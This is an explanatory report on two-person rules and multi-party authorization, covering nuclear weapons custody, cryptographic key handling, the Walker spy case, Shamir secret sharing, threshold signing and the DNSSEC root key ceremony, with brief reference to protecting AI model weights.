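# Two-person integrity and multi-party authorization for sensitive data releases

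## What a two-person rule does and the terms it uses

A two-person rule is a security procedure that prevents any one person from carrying out a sensitive act alone. A second authorized person must be in the room, hold part of what the act requires, or approve it beforehand. Banks apply such rules to vaults, armed forces to nuclear weapons and encryption keys, and software companies to changes in their own systems. In *Two-Person Control*, a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, Pedersen (2017) found the practice in use on British gold shipments by 1855.

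Suppose an analyst on a classified network wants to send a map to a partner who works on an unclassified one. The analyst selects the file, states where it is going and why, and takes the request to a colleague with authority over such transfers. The colleague opens the file, looks for anything classified, and approves or refuses the transfer. The file goes onto a disc only after the colleague approves. The analyst is called the requester, and the colleague is called the approver.

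The US Department of Defense announced a rule of this kind on November 28, 2010, as newspapers prepared to publish stolen State Department documents received from WikiLeaks. *Wikileaks* (Whitman, 2010), a statement from the Pentagon's public affairs office, described "two-person handling rules" for moving data from classified to unclassified systems, intended to ensure proper oversight and reduce the chance of unauthorized release. The department was also disabling its classified computers' ability to write to removable media and limiting transfers to a few machines, on the model of a supervised kiosk. Without those measures, an employee could have avoided the second person by copying the data at another computer.

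### The official definitions

The Committee on National Security Systems (2015), which sets minimum security standards for US national security systems, defines two versions of the rule in its glossary, CNSSI 4009. One is two-person integrity (TPI), which means storing and handling "certain COMSEC keying material" so that no one can access it alone. COMSEC is short for communications security, and keying material means the secret keys that encryption equipment needs. At least two authorized people must be present, and each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized security procedures in the task.

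Two-person control is "the continuous surveillance and control of material at all times" by at least two authorized people. They must meet the same test of competence and also know the established security requirements. According to a note in the glossary, two-person control applies to the communications material of nuclear command and control, and two-person integrity (TPI) applies only to keying material.

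Both definitions concern physical material and the people near it. Neither mentions a request or an approval, and neither covers a computer file if read literally. Both require competence, so a guard who stands beside the safe without understanding the task does not satisfy either one. This requirement is the most useful part to apply to data.

Other sources use the terms more loosely. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalog of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats "two-person control" as another name for dual authorization, in which two authorized people must approve a command before it runs. Dual authorization involves no continuous surveillance, and the two people need not be in the same building. Yet the *two-person control* entry in NIST's online glossary repeats the CNSSI 4009 wording about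 surveillance at all times. Multi-party authorization is a clearer name for the software version, in which a system runs an action only after one or more people other than the requester have approved it.

### Dual control, split knowledge, separation of duties and authentication

Dual control means that a mechanism takes two people to operate. The safe deposit box is a familiar example. In a case that ended in the US Supreme Court, the National Safe Deposit Company of Illinois argued that its boxes opened only with two keys or two combinations, the customer's and the company's. Pedersen quotes the company as also saying that it did not know who owned the securities inside. The clerk who turned the company's key helped open the box but had little basis for judging what the customer put in or took out.

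Split knowledge applies the same idea to a secret, such as a vault combination or a cryptographic key. Different people or teams each keep one part, so none of them knows the whole. A designer can also set a quorum, so that any k of n holders can rebuild the secret. The protection ends once the holders combine the parts, because anyone who captures the result can then use it alone.

Separation of duties divides a process among several roles. In NIST's example, the staff who administer access controls do not also administer audit functions, so no one can both grant an improper permission and delete the record of it. People in the two roles may never look at the same transaction. Terminology is again inconsistent, as Pedersen found that the financial industry calls two-person control itself "segregation of duties" and the information technology industry calls it "separation of duties".

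Multi-factor authentication differs from a two-person rule because it asks one person for several proofs of identity, such as a password, a badge and a fingerprint, without requiring a second person to consider whether the act should go ahead. The Committee on National Security Systems defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. An employee who plans to steal a file can pass this check using their own credentials. Google's book on security engineering describes a stronger variant, called three-factor authorization, in which the requester must confirm a risky command on a separate, hardened phone. According to the book, this step protects against a broad compromise of the company's workstations but does not, on its own, protect against insiders.

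### Release, egress and model weights

A release, such as that of the analyst's map, is a deliberate transfer of data from a protected network to a less protected one. Egress is broader and covers all data flowing out of a protected computing environment, including routine traffic that nobody considers item by item. Outward transfers need particular care because, as NIST points out, an organization can directly protect information only while it remains inside the organization's system. In artificial intelligence, much of the concern is about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without its developer's consent. A weight enclave is a small, isolated computing zone where the weights are both stored and used, so that a thief has to get them across its boundary.

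### Four threats

A second person may help against an insider acting alone, an outsider with a stolen account, an honest mistake, or an employee acting under threat, but no arrangement protects against all four equally well.

| Arrangement | Lone insider | Stolen account | Honest mistake | Coerced employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person integrity | Blocks | Blocks remote use | Helps if the second person checks the task | Weak if attackers can reach both people |
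| Multi-party authorization | Blocks | Blocks unless the approver's account falls too | Helps if the approver can examine the act | Helps if the approver is out of reach |
| Dual control | Blocks | Blocks if the second key is out of the thief's reach | Little help | Weak if attackers can reach both keyholders |
| Split knowledge | Blocks until the parts come together | Yields only one part | Little help | Weak if attackers can reach enough holders |
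| Separation of duties | Limits what one person can do | Limits what one account can do | May reveal the error later | Limits what the victim can hand over |
| Multi-factor authentication | No help | Makes the theft harder | No help | No help |

Most two-person rules are meant to guard against a lone insider, and Edward Snowden is the usual example. Snowden was a contractor in Hawaii for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, said Snowden was a system administrator whose job was to move data and who had access to thumb drives, according to DVIDS's *Alexander*, an official defense news report. *The NSA and Snowden*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that he took up to 1.7 million documents. The agency responded with its own two-person rule. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes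 a news report that an administrator could now access or move key information only with another administrator present, though the change would take time because there were some 15,000 sites to fix. Sampson, covering Alexander's testimony to Congress, reported that the rule would apply to copying data from a secure network onto removable storage.

*The NSA and Snowden* recommends a software version of the two-person rule, in which one administrator places a change in a queue and a second, who cannot start such requests, must approve it. The article estimates that doubling the NSA's 1,000 system administrators would have added about 1% to its payroll. That figure leaves out the time people lose waiting for approval.

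An attacker with a stolen account, meaning one employee's password or control of one employee's computer, can submit a request but cannot approve it. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, product documentation from a cloud data company, describes an intruder who uses a single administrator's account to switch off an organization's multi-factor authentication or disable its encryption keys. Requiring a second approval forces the intruder to compromise several accounts. Google cautions that approvers often all use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into many. A rule requiring physical presence protects better against stolen accounts, because an attacker who has only a password cannot enter the room.

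Snowden's case also shows that insider theft can involve stolen accounts. He used the accounts of officials with higher clearances than his own, and he tricked at least one colleague into giving up a password. *The NSA and Snowden* argues that requiring a password and fingerprint, checked against databases outside his control, would have prevented the impersonation. A two-person rule still needs authentication, because a requester who can log in as the approver can approve their own request.

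An employee may also make an honest mistake, such as attaching the wrong file or overlooking a classified page in a long document. Two people can authorize the wrong file as easily as the right one, so the second person is likely to notice the mistake only if they examine the content or the procedure. NIST describes a related use of human review in controlling information flows, in which organizations use automated filters where a machine can make the decision and may add or substitute a person where it cannot.

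Two-person rules have their worst record against coercion. In November 1983 six armed men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport and poured accelerant over the two guards who held the vault keys. Each guard knew part of the combination. An employee working with the robbers had told them which two to threaten, and they left with three tons of gold. In December 2004 another gang took hostages from the households of two officials who held vault keys at the Northern Bank in Belfast. The two men worked until closing time, then let the robbers in, and the bank lost £26.5 million. In both robberies the rule meant that the attackers had to threaten two people instead of one, and they had found out who those two were.

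Pedersen, who recounts both robberies, found no early banking practice aimed at threats of this severity. A modern procedure for opening a credit union branch comes closer to addressing them. One employee goes in alone while a colleague watches from outside with an open phone line. The employee inside cannot open the vault without the watcher and has to come back out to give an agreed all-clear sign. If the employee does not give the sign within a set time, the watcher calls the police. This defense depends on keeping the second person at a distance, and a rule that requires two people in the same room does not do that.

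### What the second person needs

A second person adds protection only if they can understand the act, are independent of the requester, and have the power to stop it.

How well an approver understands a request depends on what they can see. Google recommends asking for approval of one narrow, well-specified action where possible. An approver who admits a colleague to a group with broad access has agreed to everything the colleague later does with that access. The approver could open and read the analyst's map, but could only have vouched for the analyst if the file had been an encrypted archive.

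Independence can also fail when one person gets access to both keys. The 1855 gold shipments left London in safes with two locks, and the South-Eastern Railway kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone so that nobody could open a safe on the train. A career criminal obtained a wax impression of the London key from a railway employee and made his own impression of the Folkestone key, which lay in an unlocked cupboard. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants at safe deposit vaults were handling both keys themselves, sometimes out of the customer's sight. Rank can also undermine independence. Google warns that an engineer may not feel free to refuse a manager or someone standing over the engineer's desk. It suggests independent audits of some or all approvals of a given type, or a way to refer approvals to a security team afterward. NIST advises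 organizations to consider rotating the duty so that the same two people do not have time to arrange to collude.

The approver's power to stop the act is partly technical, since the transfer has to wait for the approver's answer. It is also social, and Google tells designers to "make sure the technology and social dynamics allow someone to say no". The Committee on National Security Systems uses a separate term, witness, for a designated person who observes and testifies to the inventory or destruction of communications security material. A witness may discourage a theft and can describe it later. A colleague who is only required to be in the room while someone copies files has a witness's role, unless that colleague can also halt the copying.

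NIST tells organizations to weigh the risk of dual authorization where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. Its catalog also includes an audited override for emergencies such as a threat to life. An emergency override lets one person act without the usual approval when waiting would do harm, which leaves the audit record as the main check on that person.

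## The nuclear weapons rule that two people be present

Under the two-person concept, US nuclear weapons rules require that nobody be alone with a weapon or one of its critical components. The armed forces and the Energy Department have specified what the second person must know, what they must be able to see, and what they must do when something goes wrong.

### Origins around 1960

An encyclopedia entry, *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, dates the "two-man rule" to the late 1950s, when civilian officials were trying to regain control over weapons that the armed forces had stationed around the world. The rule required two people to act simultaneously to fire a nuclear weapon, which reduced the risk of one deranged officer firing it alone.

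That left open who controlled American weapons on allied airfields. In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *Harold M. Agnew* (Garwin, 2015) describes aircraft in Germany ready to take off with American bombs and German pilots. The only protection against a pilot attacking on his own initiative was one US soldier with an automatic rifle at the end of the runway. A declassified paper at the National Security Archive records the committee's long-standing worry that American custody of such weapons was "fictional".

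Agnew told the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project that the soldier he met was eighteen or nineteen. He asked what the soldier would do if four pilots came out and got into their aircraft. According to *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014), Agnew recalled on film that the sentry was unsure and that he advised the sentry to shoot at the bombs.

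The visit led Agnew to propose a lock rather than a second sentry. He worked with Donald Cotter of the Sandia laboratory on a device later named the permissive action link, which keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The code initially had four digits and later six, and too many wrong attempts disabled the weapon until the manufacturer rebuilt it. Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation had called for such a lock in 1958, though Garwin writes that Agnew learned of this only in 2012.

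Agnew remembered the military objecting that the lock implied distrust and that the code might not arrive when it was needed. The U.S. Air Force doctrine document *Nuclear Surety* (2020) calls the tension behind the second objection the "usability paradox". An enemy must believe that the weapons are ready for rapid use, yet no individual should be able to use them without authority. But Air Force general John D. Stevenson supported the lock because it let him disperse his weapons more widely without worrying that somebody would use them.

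*NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (Rizzuto, 2018) dates the options paper for President Kennedy to May 22, 1962, and the outline of a crash program for weapons in Europe to June 6. Garwin, who helped promote the idea in the White House, recalls that he and his colleagues worked out the cost only afterward. The total was $140 million, or $20,000 for each of 7,000 weapons.

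Requiring two soldiers to be present protects against one acting alone, but the two could still act together. A coded lock also protects against that, because someone elsewhere holds the code.

### What the rule requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon or designated components. Both must be able to recognize a wrong procedure and know the requirements that apply, as with two-person control of communications material.

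The Air Force now claims less for the two-person rule than it once did. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (U.S. Air Force, 2013), or Instruction 91-104, described the rule as a way to ensure that nobody acting alone could commit an error or an unauthorized act. In March 2020 the Air Force moved the rule into a broader instruction, 91-101, where it says only that the rule should "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act (U.S. Air Force, 2020). The newer wording is more realistic, since even a qualified colleague can look away for a moment.

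A team consists of at least two people, and each must meet five conditions:

- certification under the personnel reliability program, which screens people for nuclear duties
- knowledge of the safety and security requirements of the task
- the ability to detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure promptly
- completed training in nuclear weapons safety and security
- an assignment to that particular task

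Under the 2020 text, a commander must also authorize each team member, and a supervisor must verify that each one qualifies. A trained mechanic who happens to be nearby does not count as a member. The guard who controls the entrance cannot form a team with somebody inside. An unqualified person may enter to do a specific job only if a two-person team escorts them, and the escorts must be able to recognize an incorrect action.

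Team members must act immediately to stop an incorrect or unauthorized act, and must report it. They must stay until authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. Military personnel who ignore these duties violate Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, so a junior member who stops a senior one is carrying out a legal duty.

The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, a chapter from an older order, requires each person to have technical knowledge and to be "in a position to detect" incorrect or unauthorized operations, so an expert behind a partition would not qualify. The chapter applies to any area that contains a nuclear explosive or its principal components, which are the main explosive charge and the pit, the weapon's fissile core.

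Neither the service nor the department requires two people to watch each other continuously. The Air Force counts it as a violation when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon or critical component, whether or not they did so. Team members may briefly lose sight of each other if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. When three or more people are present, one may go into a lavatory inside the protected area if the lavatory gives no access to the weapon and the others know where that person is and why.

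Crews may also depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. War exercises do not count as emergencies. Even in an emergency, the Department of Defense forbids anyone to expend a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

A weapon's own safety rules can authorize other exceptions. Earlier wording from the Department of Defense gave "alert fly" as an example, and the Air Force still has a rule for pilots of single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. Such a pilot is alone with the weapon after takeoff, but if the weapon has a permissive action link, the pilot needs a code before it will work.

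### No-lone zones, seals and launch keys

A no-lone zone is an area where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. The Air Force marks these zones at entry points inside a building and prohibits exterior signs that would identify them.

When no team is present, locks enforce the two-person rule. One approved storage method for critical components is a reinforced concrete vault inside a no-lone zone. Every entrance has either two padlocks that no individual can open alone or one lock that requires two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors cover every opening larger than 96 square inches and report to a remote station staffed at all times.

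The Air Force combines these measures during maintenance at Minuteman missile launch sites. After crews have removed all critical components from the launch center, one qualified person may watch the access door alone. The door has two combination locks. If the watcher knows one combination, the maintenance team keeps the other and closes the door with a numbered wire seal. The team checks the seal's number with someone off site when they attach it and when they break it. The Air Force issues the seals daily and allows no spares at the site, which makes it hard for an intruder to replace a broken one unnoticed.

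A seal can reveal tampering but cannot prevent it. Under the 2013 instruction, only two-person teams could install seals or check that they were intact, and other people had to store and account for the unused ones. A unit that finds a broken seal must investigate, keep control of the system, and verify its integrity before resealing it.

The Air Force does not accept tamper seals in place of two-person control over components that have carried an operational code nobody can overwrite. If a code device has no approved procedure for removing it from certified use, two-person control normally continues until new codes supersede the ones inside. A person who has read a code can use it elsewhere, and an intact seal will not show whether that has happened.

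*Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser on the Titan II missile, which would not launch unless two people turned their keys at the same time. The switches were too far apart for one person to operate both, so an officer who stole a colleague's key would still have needed a second person to turn it.

Minuteman launches also require agreement between separate crews. Two officers in an underground launch center check an order against sealed codes and turn their keys together. A crew in another launch center normally has to do the same before the missiles will launch, so a conspiracy would need four people in two places.

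That protection is weaker if one crew can deceive the other. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told Burr that two crew members could have composed a complete and valid launch order that could have gone out to the entire strategic missile force. He also said Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977. If Blair was right, honest crews elsewhere could have checked a false order, found it authentic, and turned their keys. A second crew is an independent check only if its orders come through a channel that the first crew cannot use to send false ones.

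### The personnel reliability program

Two people who both want to commit sabotage can do so while following a rule that two people be present. The personnel reliability program is meant to make such pairs unlikely. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) divides the relevant jobs into critical positions, typically for people with both access and technical knowledge, and controlled positions, typically for people with access but no technical knowledge.

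A certifying official decides whether a candidate is reliable. The official interviews the candidate in person and reviews the background investigation and personnel file, while medical staff examine the health records. Candidates must show technical ability, and everyone in the program is tested for drugs. Critical positions require eligibility for Top Secret information, and controlled positions for Secret information. Investigators repeat the background check every five years.

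Evaluation continues between those checks. Certifying officials must observe members frequently, and members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. They also agree to let officials examine records of their lives on and off duty, including medical, police and credit records. Debt can give someone a motive to break the law, and a secret can expose them to blackmail. The duty to report is probably the least dependable part of this evaluation, because a friend can lose their job over an honest report.

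Officials can suspend a person for up to three months at first and extend the suspension to a year. Suspected suicidal behavior leads to suspension until a mental health assessment is complete. Decertification removes a person from nuclear duties and requires written reasons and a second official's review. It is mandatory in several cases:

- the official loses confidence in the person's reliability
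- the person loses their security clearance
- the person has trafficked in drugs
- the person has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks
- a clinician diagnoses severe substance use disorder
- the person fails the treatment prescribed for alcohol use disorder

This screening matters because it makes a pair of saboteurs less likely. If one certified person in a thousand would help with sabotage, supervisors pair people at random, and people's intentions are independent, about one pair in a million would consist of two potential saboteurs. Halving the number of potential saboteurs would cut the number of such pairs to a quarter. But neither assumption about pairing and independence is safe. A saboteur can recruit a colleague, and people who work together can pick up the same bad habits, as missile officers did in the exam cheating that came to light in 2014.

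Under Department of Defense rules, people whose investigations are incomplete may receive interim certification, which supervisors and entry guards can see on access lists. Two people with interim certification may not work as a pair, so every team has at least one member who has passed the full screening.

The program also helps keep the second person fit to notice mistakes, since a loyal colleague who is too tired or distressed to follow the procedure is a poor check on anyone else. If medication or short-term stress may impair someone's performance, the certifying official decides whether to remove them temporarily from nuclear duties.

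### How copying a file differs

A two-person rule works well for nuclear weapons because people seldom handle them, each one is a physical object, crews follow a script, and a trained colleague can see many departures from that script. These conditions hold only partly when someone copies a file.

Nuclear operations are rare enough for the armed forces to assign two qualified people to each one. The Department of Defense also limits the number of people who take part and the number of positions in the reliability program. But computers copy files constantly to make backups, load programs and send data to other machines. An organization could not have two people attend every copy, so it would have to require them only for a small class of transfers, such as releases from a protected network, and use software to block other ways for data to leave.

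Copying a file is harder to detect than stealing a weapon, because the original stays in place and an inventory will not reveal the loss. A weapon thief also has to get the weapon past locks and guards. Launch codes are a closer comparison, since they too can be stolen without removing anything. But the armed forces can replace a compromised code and make the old one useless. An AI developer cannot disable stolen model weights this way, because the thief's copy will still run after the developer releases a newer model.

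The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires crews to perform nuclear surety procedures exactly as written. A second person can therefore check each action against a known sequence. An organization can script file transfers similarly, with a fixed format, destination and order of steps, although the contents will still vary. A checklist could confirm that the analyst's map went to the right partner, but somebody would have to judge whether it contained classified information.

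A trained colleague can see a hand on the wrong switch or a broken seal, but only if they look. In 2007 a bomber left Minot Air Force Base with six nuclear-armed missiles that its crew did not know were aboard. An unauthorized data transfer may not be visible even to a colleague who is watching the screen. They can read the command and the file name, but the name may not match the contents, and another program may be copying something else in the background. To detect the transfer, they need a tool that can inspect the file and record what leaves the system, and they have to trust that tool.

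Carrying a storage drive out of a locked room is closer to the nuclear case because an organization can make such trips rare, write a procedure for them, and have two people confirm that only one drive leaves. But those two people cannot tell what is on the drive by looking at it.

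## Splitting a key so that no one person can use it

Cryptographic keys are as easy to copy as any other data. Anyone with a copy of a key, the matching equipment and a recording of the encrypted messages can read those messages. The US armed forces therefore keep their Top Secret keys under two-person integrity (TPI) from the day the keys arrive until two people destroy them.

The Military Sealift Command's *Communications Policy and Procedures Manual* (2003), which covers keys aboard the Navy's supply ships, requires two authorized people to stay in constant view of each other and of the key whenever either of them handles it. Between uses, the key sits in a safe with two combinations, "A" and "B", and nobody may know both. These rules apply only at the Top Secret level, where they cover paper keys, the portable devices that load keys into encryption equipment, and any machine from which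 someone could extract a key. One person may handle a Secret key alone.

Destroying an expired key also takes two people. One reads out the item's title, edition and number while the other marks the record, and then they swap roles. One of them feeds the material into the destruction device while the other watches. Without a witness, a custodian could log a key as destroyed but keep it, and an expired key still unlocks any old messages an enemy has recorded.

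The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) distinguishes two-person integrity from a no-lone zone. In a no-lone zone, which applies around equipment that already contains a Top Secret key, two people need only be in the same area. Under two-person integrity, both must take a direct part in opening the safe, moving the key or loading it. One cleared person may carry a key still in the National Security Agency's protective packaging, but a second person must inspect the package for tampering when it arrives. The Air Force also keeps a central record of safe combinations for emergencies and packages each combination separately. Anyone who could open two of those packages unnoticed could open a safe alone, so the record needs as much protection as the safes.

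The second person may know less than the first. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020) lets commanders give a "two-person integrity-only" role to people who hold the right clearance but have not finished their training. They may serve as the second member of a pair but may not have a login to the key management system, which limits the harm they could do. But the official definition requires each person to be able to detect an incorrect procedure, and someone who has not finished the training is less likely to notice one.

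### The Walker spy ring

John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, showed how much damage one person with access to keys could do. In October 1967 he was a watch officer at the Atlantic submarine force's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he photocopied the following month's settings for the KL-47 encryption machine at work, put the copy in his pocket, and drove to the Soviet embassy in Washington the next day. The Soviets compared the list with papers from another spy, decided it was genuine, and paid him a few thousand dollars.

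In early January 1968 Walker delivered a list of keys for a newer machine, the KW-7. Later that month North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7 and its manuals aboard. Designers of encryption machines assume that an enemy will eventually capture one, so they rely on the keys, which Walker was selling, to keep messages secret.

As an armed forces courier, he could carry documents from headquarters to his room without an accomplice at work. He photographed them there with a miniature camera. A custodian who counted the key lists afterward would have found nothing missing.

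Screening did not stop Walker either. He had passed the personnel reliability program years before he began to spy, and he later forged papers showing that his security clearance had been renewed. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *HPSCI Report* (1987) found a similar weakness in several other cases, where intelligence employees met the standards when hired, decided to spy later, and were never routinely reinvestigated.

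Walker retired from the Navy in 1976 and ran the ring from outside. His main source was Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman who was active by the summer of 1975. Walker's brother and son also supplied documents. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, after his former wife reported him.

*Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) reports that a Soviet defector told the FBI that Walker's information had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. Smith, a Navy captain, doubts that most of the messages had much tactical value, because many were probably months old by the time the Soviets read them. He thinks the ring did more harm by showing the Soviet Navy where it lagged and what weapons the Americans were developing. Walker said he had supplied mostly old key lists, but USNI News reports that few commentators believe him.

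People also disagree about whether the Navy's rules were at fault. Smith argues that the existing procedures for handling keys and investigating staff would have been adequate if everyone had followed them. Major Laura Heath judges the system more harshly in a 2001 thesis, asking why it was "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone" (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2009, *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*). Better enforcement might have caught the forged clearance, but Walker's job gave him access to keys, and a rule that lets one cleared person handle a key alone offers little protection against theft by that person.

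Two-person custody would have made the thefts harder. Walker and Whitworth were at different posts by 1975, so each would have needed a willing or careless colleague nearby. Two-person integrity covers only keys, so it would not have protected the war plans, operational orders and technical manuals that the ring also copied.

### What changed after the arrests

The Navy announced its first measures in June 1985. Nearly 900,000 of the department's one million people held security clearances, and Navy Secretary John Lehman said he would cut the number by 10% soon and eventually by half. The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* also reports random inspections aboard ships and strict enforcement of an existing rule that two people be present when anyone destroyed secret documents. The Navy then replaced about half of its roughly 1,250 custodians of communications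 security material, a move it called precautionary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger appointed a wider inquiry under a retired general, Richard Stilwell. The Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices' *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985) made 63 recommendations. It avoided citing the Walker case as a reason for any of them, because prosecutions were still under way, but several fit the case closely:

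- People should not work alone where Top Secret material is in use or stored, unless the head of their military department or agency grants a waiver.
- Organizations should control copying more tightly, for example by requiring two people to be present, locking up the copiers, or letting only designated clerks use them.
- People with long-term access to large quantities of cryptographic material, or to especially sensitive material, should need special authorization and should agree to take a lie-detector test if asked.

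The last of these revived a Defense Department program that had formally authorized each person who handled cryptographic material. The department dropped it in 1975 because the paperwork covered hundreds of thousands of people and seemed to bring little benefit. Walker had been selling keys for eight years by then. The commission proposed a smaller program, and by 1997 the Air Force was running a cryptographic access program of this kind.

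The commission also found that many parts of the department ignored a rule requiring two witnesses to sign for the destruction of Top Secret documents. New two-person rules would have been no more useful unless somebody enforced them.

By March 1988 the Department of Defense had extended special handling of Top Secret keys to private contractors. Its *COMSEC Supplement to Industrial Security Manual for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1988) explained that hostile intelligence services treated these keys as a high-priority target.

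Two-person custody also made staffing harder. A former Navy operator, commenting on a post by Schneier (2005), recalled that the rule came after Walker's arrest and became "a scheduling nightmare", with everyone divided into two groups. This is one person's memory, but the difficulty follows from the two locks, since a shift in which everyone knows only combination A cannot open the safe.

### Shamir's secret sharing

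Two locks control who can open a safe, but once it is open, anyone present can copy the whole key inside. Split knowledge divides the key itself. Cutting the key into pieces, the obvious method, has two weaknesses. An eight-digit combination has 100 million possibilities, but if two people each memorize half of it, either of them alone has only 10,000 left to try. And if one forgets their half, the other cannot open the lock.

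The cryptographer Adi Shamir solved both problems in his 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*. His method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves its slope undetermined. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on the line.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme, known as the dealer, picks a random slope, here 3, and writes

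f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17).

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that numbers wrap around from 16 to 0. The dealer calculates one share for each holder:

- f(1) = 5 + 3 = 8, so the first share is (1, 8).
- f(2) = 5 + 6 = 11, so the second share is (2, 11).
- f(3) = 5 + 9 = 14, so the third share is (3, 14).

The dealer then destroys the slope and the original secret. When the first two holders meet, the line between their points rises from 8 to 11 in one step, so its slope is 3. They subtract the slope once to go from x = 1 back to x = 0, which gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. The first and third holders have a rise of 6 over two steps, which gives the same slope and secret.

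Working alone, the first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 8, modulo 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If the secret were 16, the slope would be 9, because 16 + 9 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely no matter how much computing power the holder has.

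Without the wraparound, a single share would reveal something about the secret. With ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, a holder whose share was 8 would know that the secret was less than 8. Real systems use a prime far larger than 17, so that the range of possible secrets covers every possible key.

Three points determine a parabola, so a dealer who wants a quorum of any three holders uses a formula with an x² term. In general, a quorum of k needs a formula whose highest power of x is k − 1. The dealer can calculate as many shares from it as there are holders.

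Holders can replace their shares without changing the secret, which helps when an employee leaves or a share may have leaked. In the example, they could add a second line that passes through the origin, such as 4x. The shares become (1, 12), (2, 2) and (3, 9), and the secret is still 5. A thief who combined the old first share with the new second share would get 14 instead of 5. But two old shares still reveal the secret, so the holders have to destroy their old shares.

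Shamir's basic method does not protect against a holder who lies. If the second holder submits 12 instead of 11, the first two shares give 4, and the first holder cannot tell that this is wrong. A third share would expose the problem, because the three points would not lie on one line. Later versions, beginning with work by Paul Feldman in 1987, let each holder check their share against information the dealer publishes.

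The dealer is a further weakness because that person knows the whole secret at the start. An organization that uses Shamir's method to protect a backup has to trust one machine both to divide the key and to restore it.

### Threshold signing

With threshold signing, the holders use a key without ever assembling it. Each holder calculates part of a digital signature from their own share, and somebody combines the parts into a normal signature. Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel described such systems in 1989.

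A small version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how this works. The public modulus is 33, the public exponent is 3, and the private exponent is 7. To sign the number 2, the owner raises it to the seventh power, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. Anyone can check it by cubing 29 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

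Two holders can split the private exponent, 7, with one taking 12 and the other 15. These shares add up to 27, which works the same way as 7 here because exponents that differ by 20 give the same result for this message and modulus.

- The first holder calculates 2¹² and gets a remainder of 4.
- The second holder calculates 2¹⁵ and gets a remainder of 32.
- Multiplying the two results gives 128, which leaves 29.

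This is the same signature the full key would have produced, but neither holder learned the other's number and no machine ever held the 7. At realistic sizes, nobody can work out a share from its partial result. This version needs both holders to sign, but combining it with Shamir's method allows any k of n holders to sign.

Holders can also generate their shares together, so that no dealer knows the key. In 2024, the Internet Research Task Force published a specification for FROST, a threshold signing method. An attacker who takes over one holder's computer gets only one share, and the holders must cooperate again for each new signature.

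### The internet's root key

The best-known public ceremony for using a shared key protects the domain name system, the directory that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged entries. Signatures at each level of the directory authenticate the keys of the level below, starting from one root key that computers are configured to trust.

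ICANN, the nonprofit organization that coordinates the system, keeps the root key in secure facilities in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, its staff and a group of outside volunteers meet at one of the facilities to use the key. They use it to sign a set of working keys, which the company Verisign uses to sign the directory day to day over the next few months.

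ICANN employees fill several of the roles. A ceremony administrator carries out the steps, an internal witness records them, and two safe controllers each open a different safe. The volunteers, called crypto officers, come from the wider internet community. Each facility has seven, and at least three must take part. A ceremony runs roughly as follows:

1. The administrator and the witness open the safe room, where nobody may be alone.
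2. One safe controller opens the safe that contains the credentials. Each crypto officer uses a personal key, together with the administrator's key, to open a deposit box inside it and remove a credential in a numbered, tamper-evident bag.
3. The other safe controller opens the equipment safe and takes out a laptop with no hard disk and a hardware security module, a device that stores the root key and is designed to erase it if somebody breaks in.
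4. Three crypto officers' credentials activate the module.
5. The administrator loads Verisign's request. A Verisign representative reads out a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and everyone compares it with the one on the screen.
6. The module signs the working keys. The participants then seal the equipment in new bags and return it to the safes.

ICANN publishes the script, streams the ceremony on video, and releases the logs afterward. Everyone in the room and anyone watching can check each action against a known sequence, much as a nuclear weapons crew can. The fingerprint also lets the participants confirm that they are signing the file Verisign sent.

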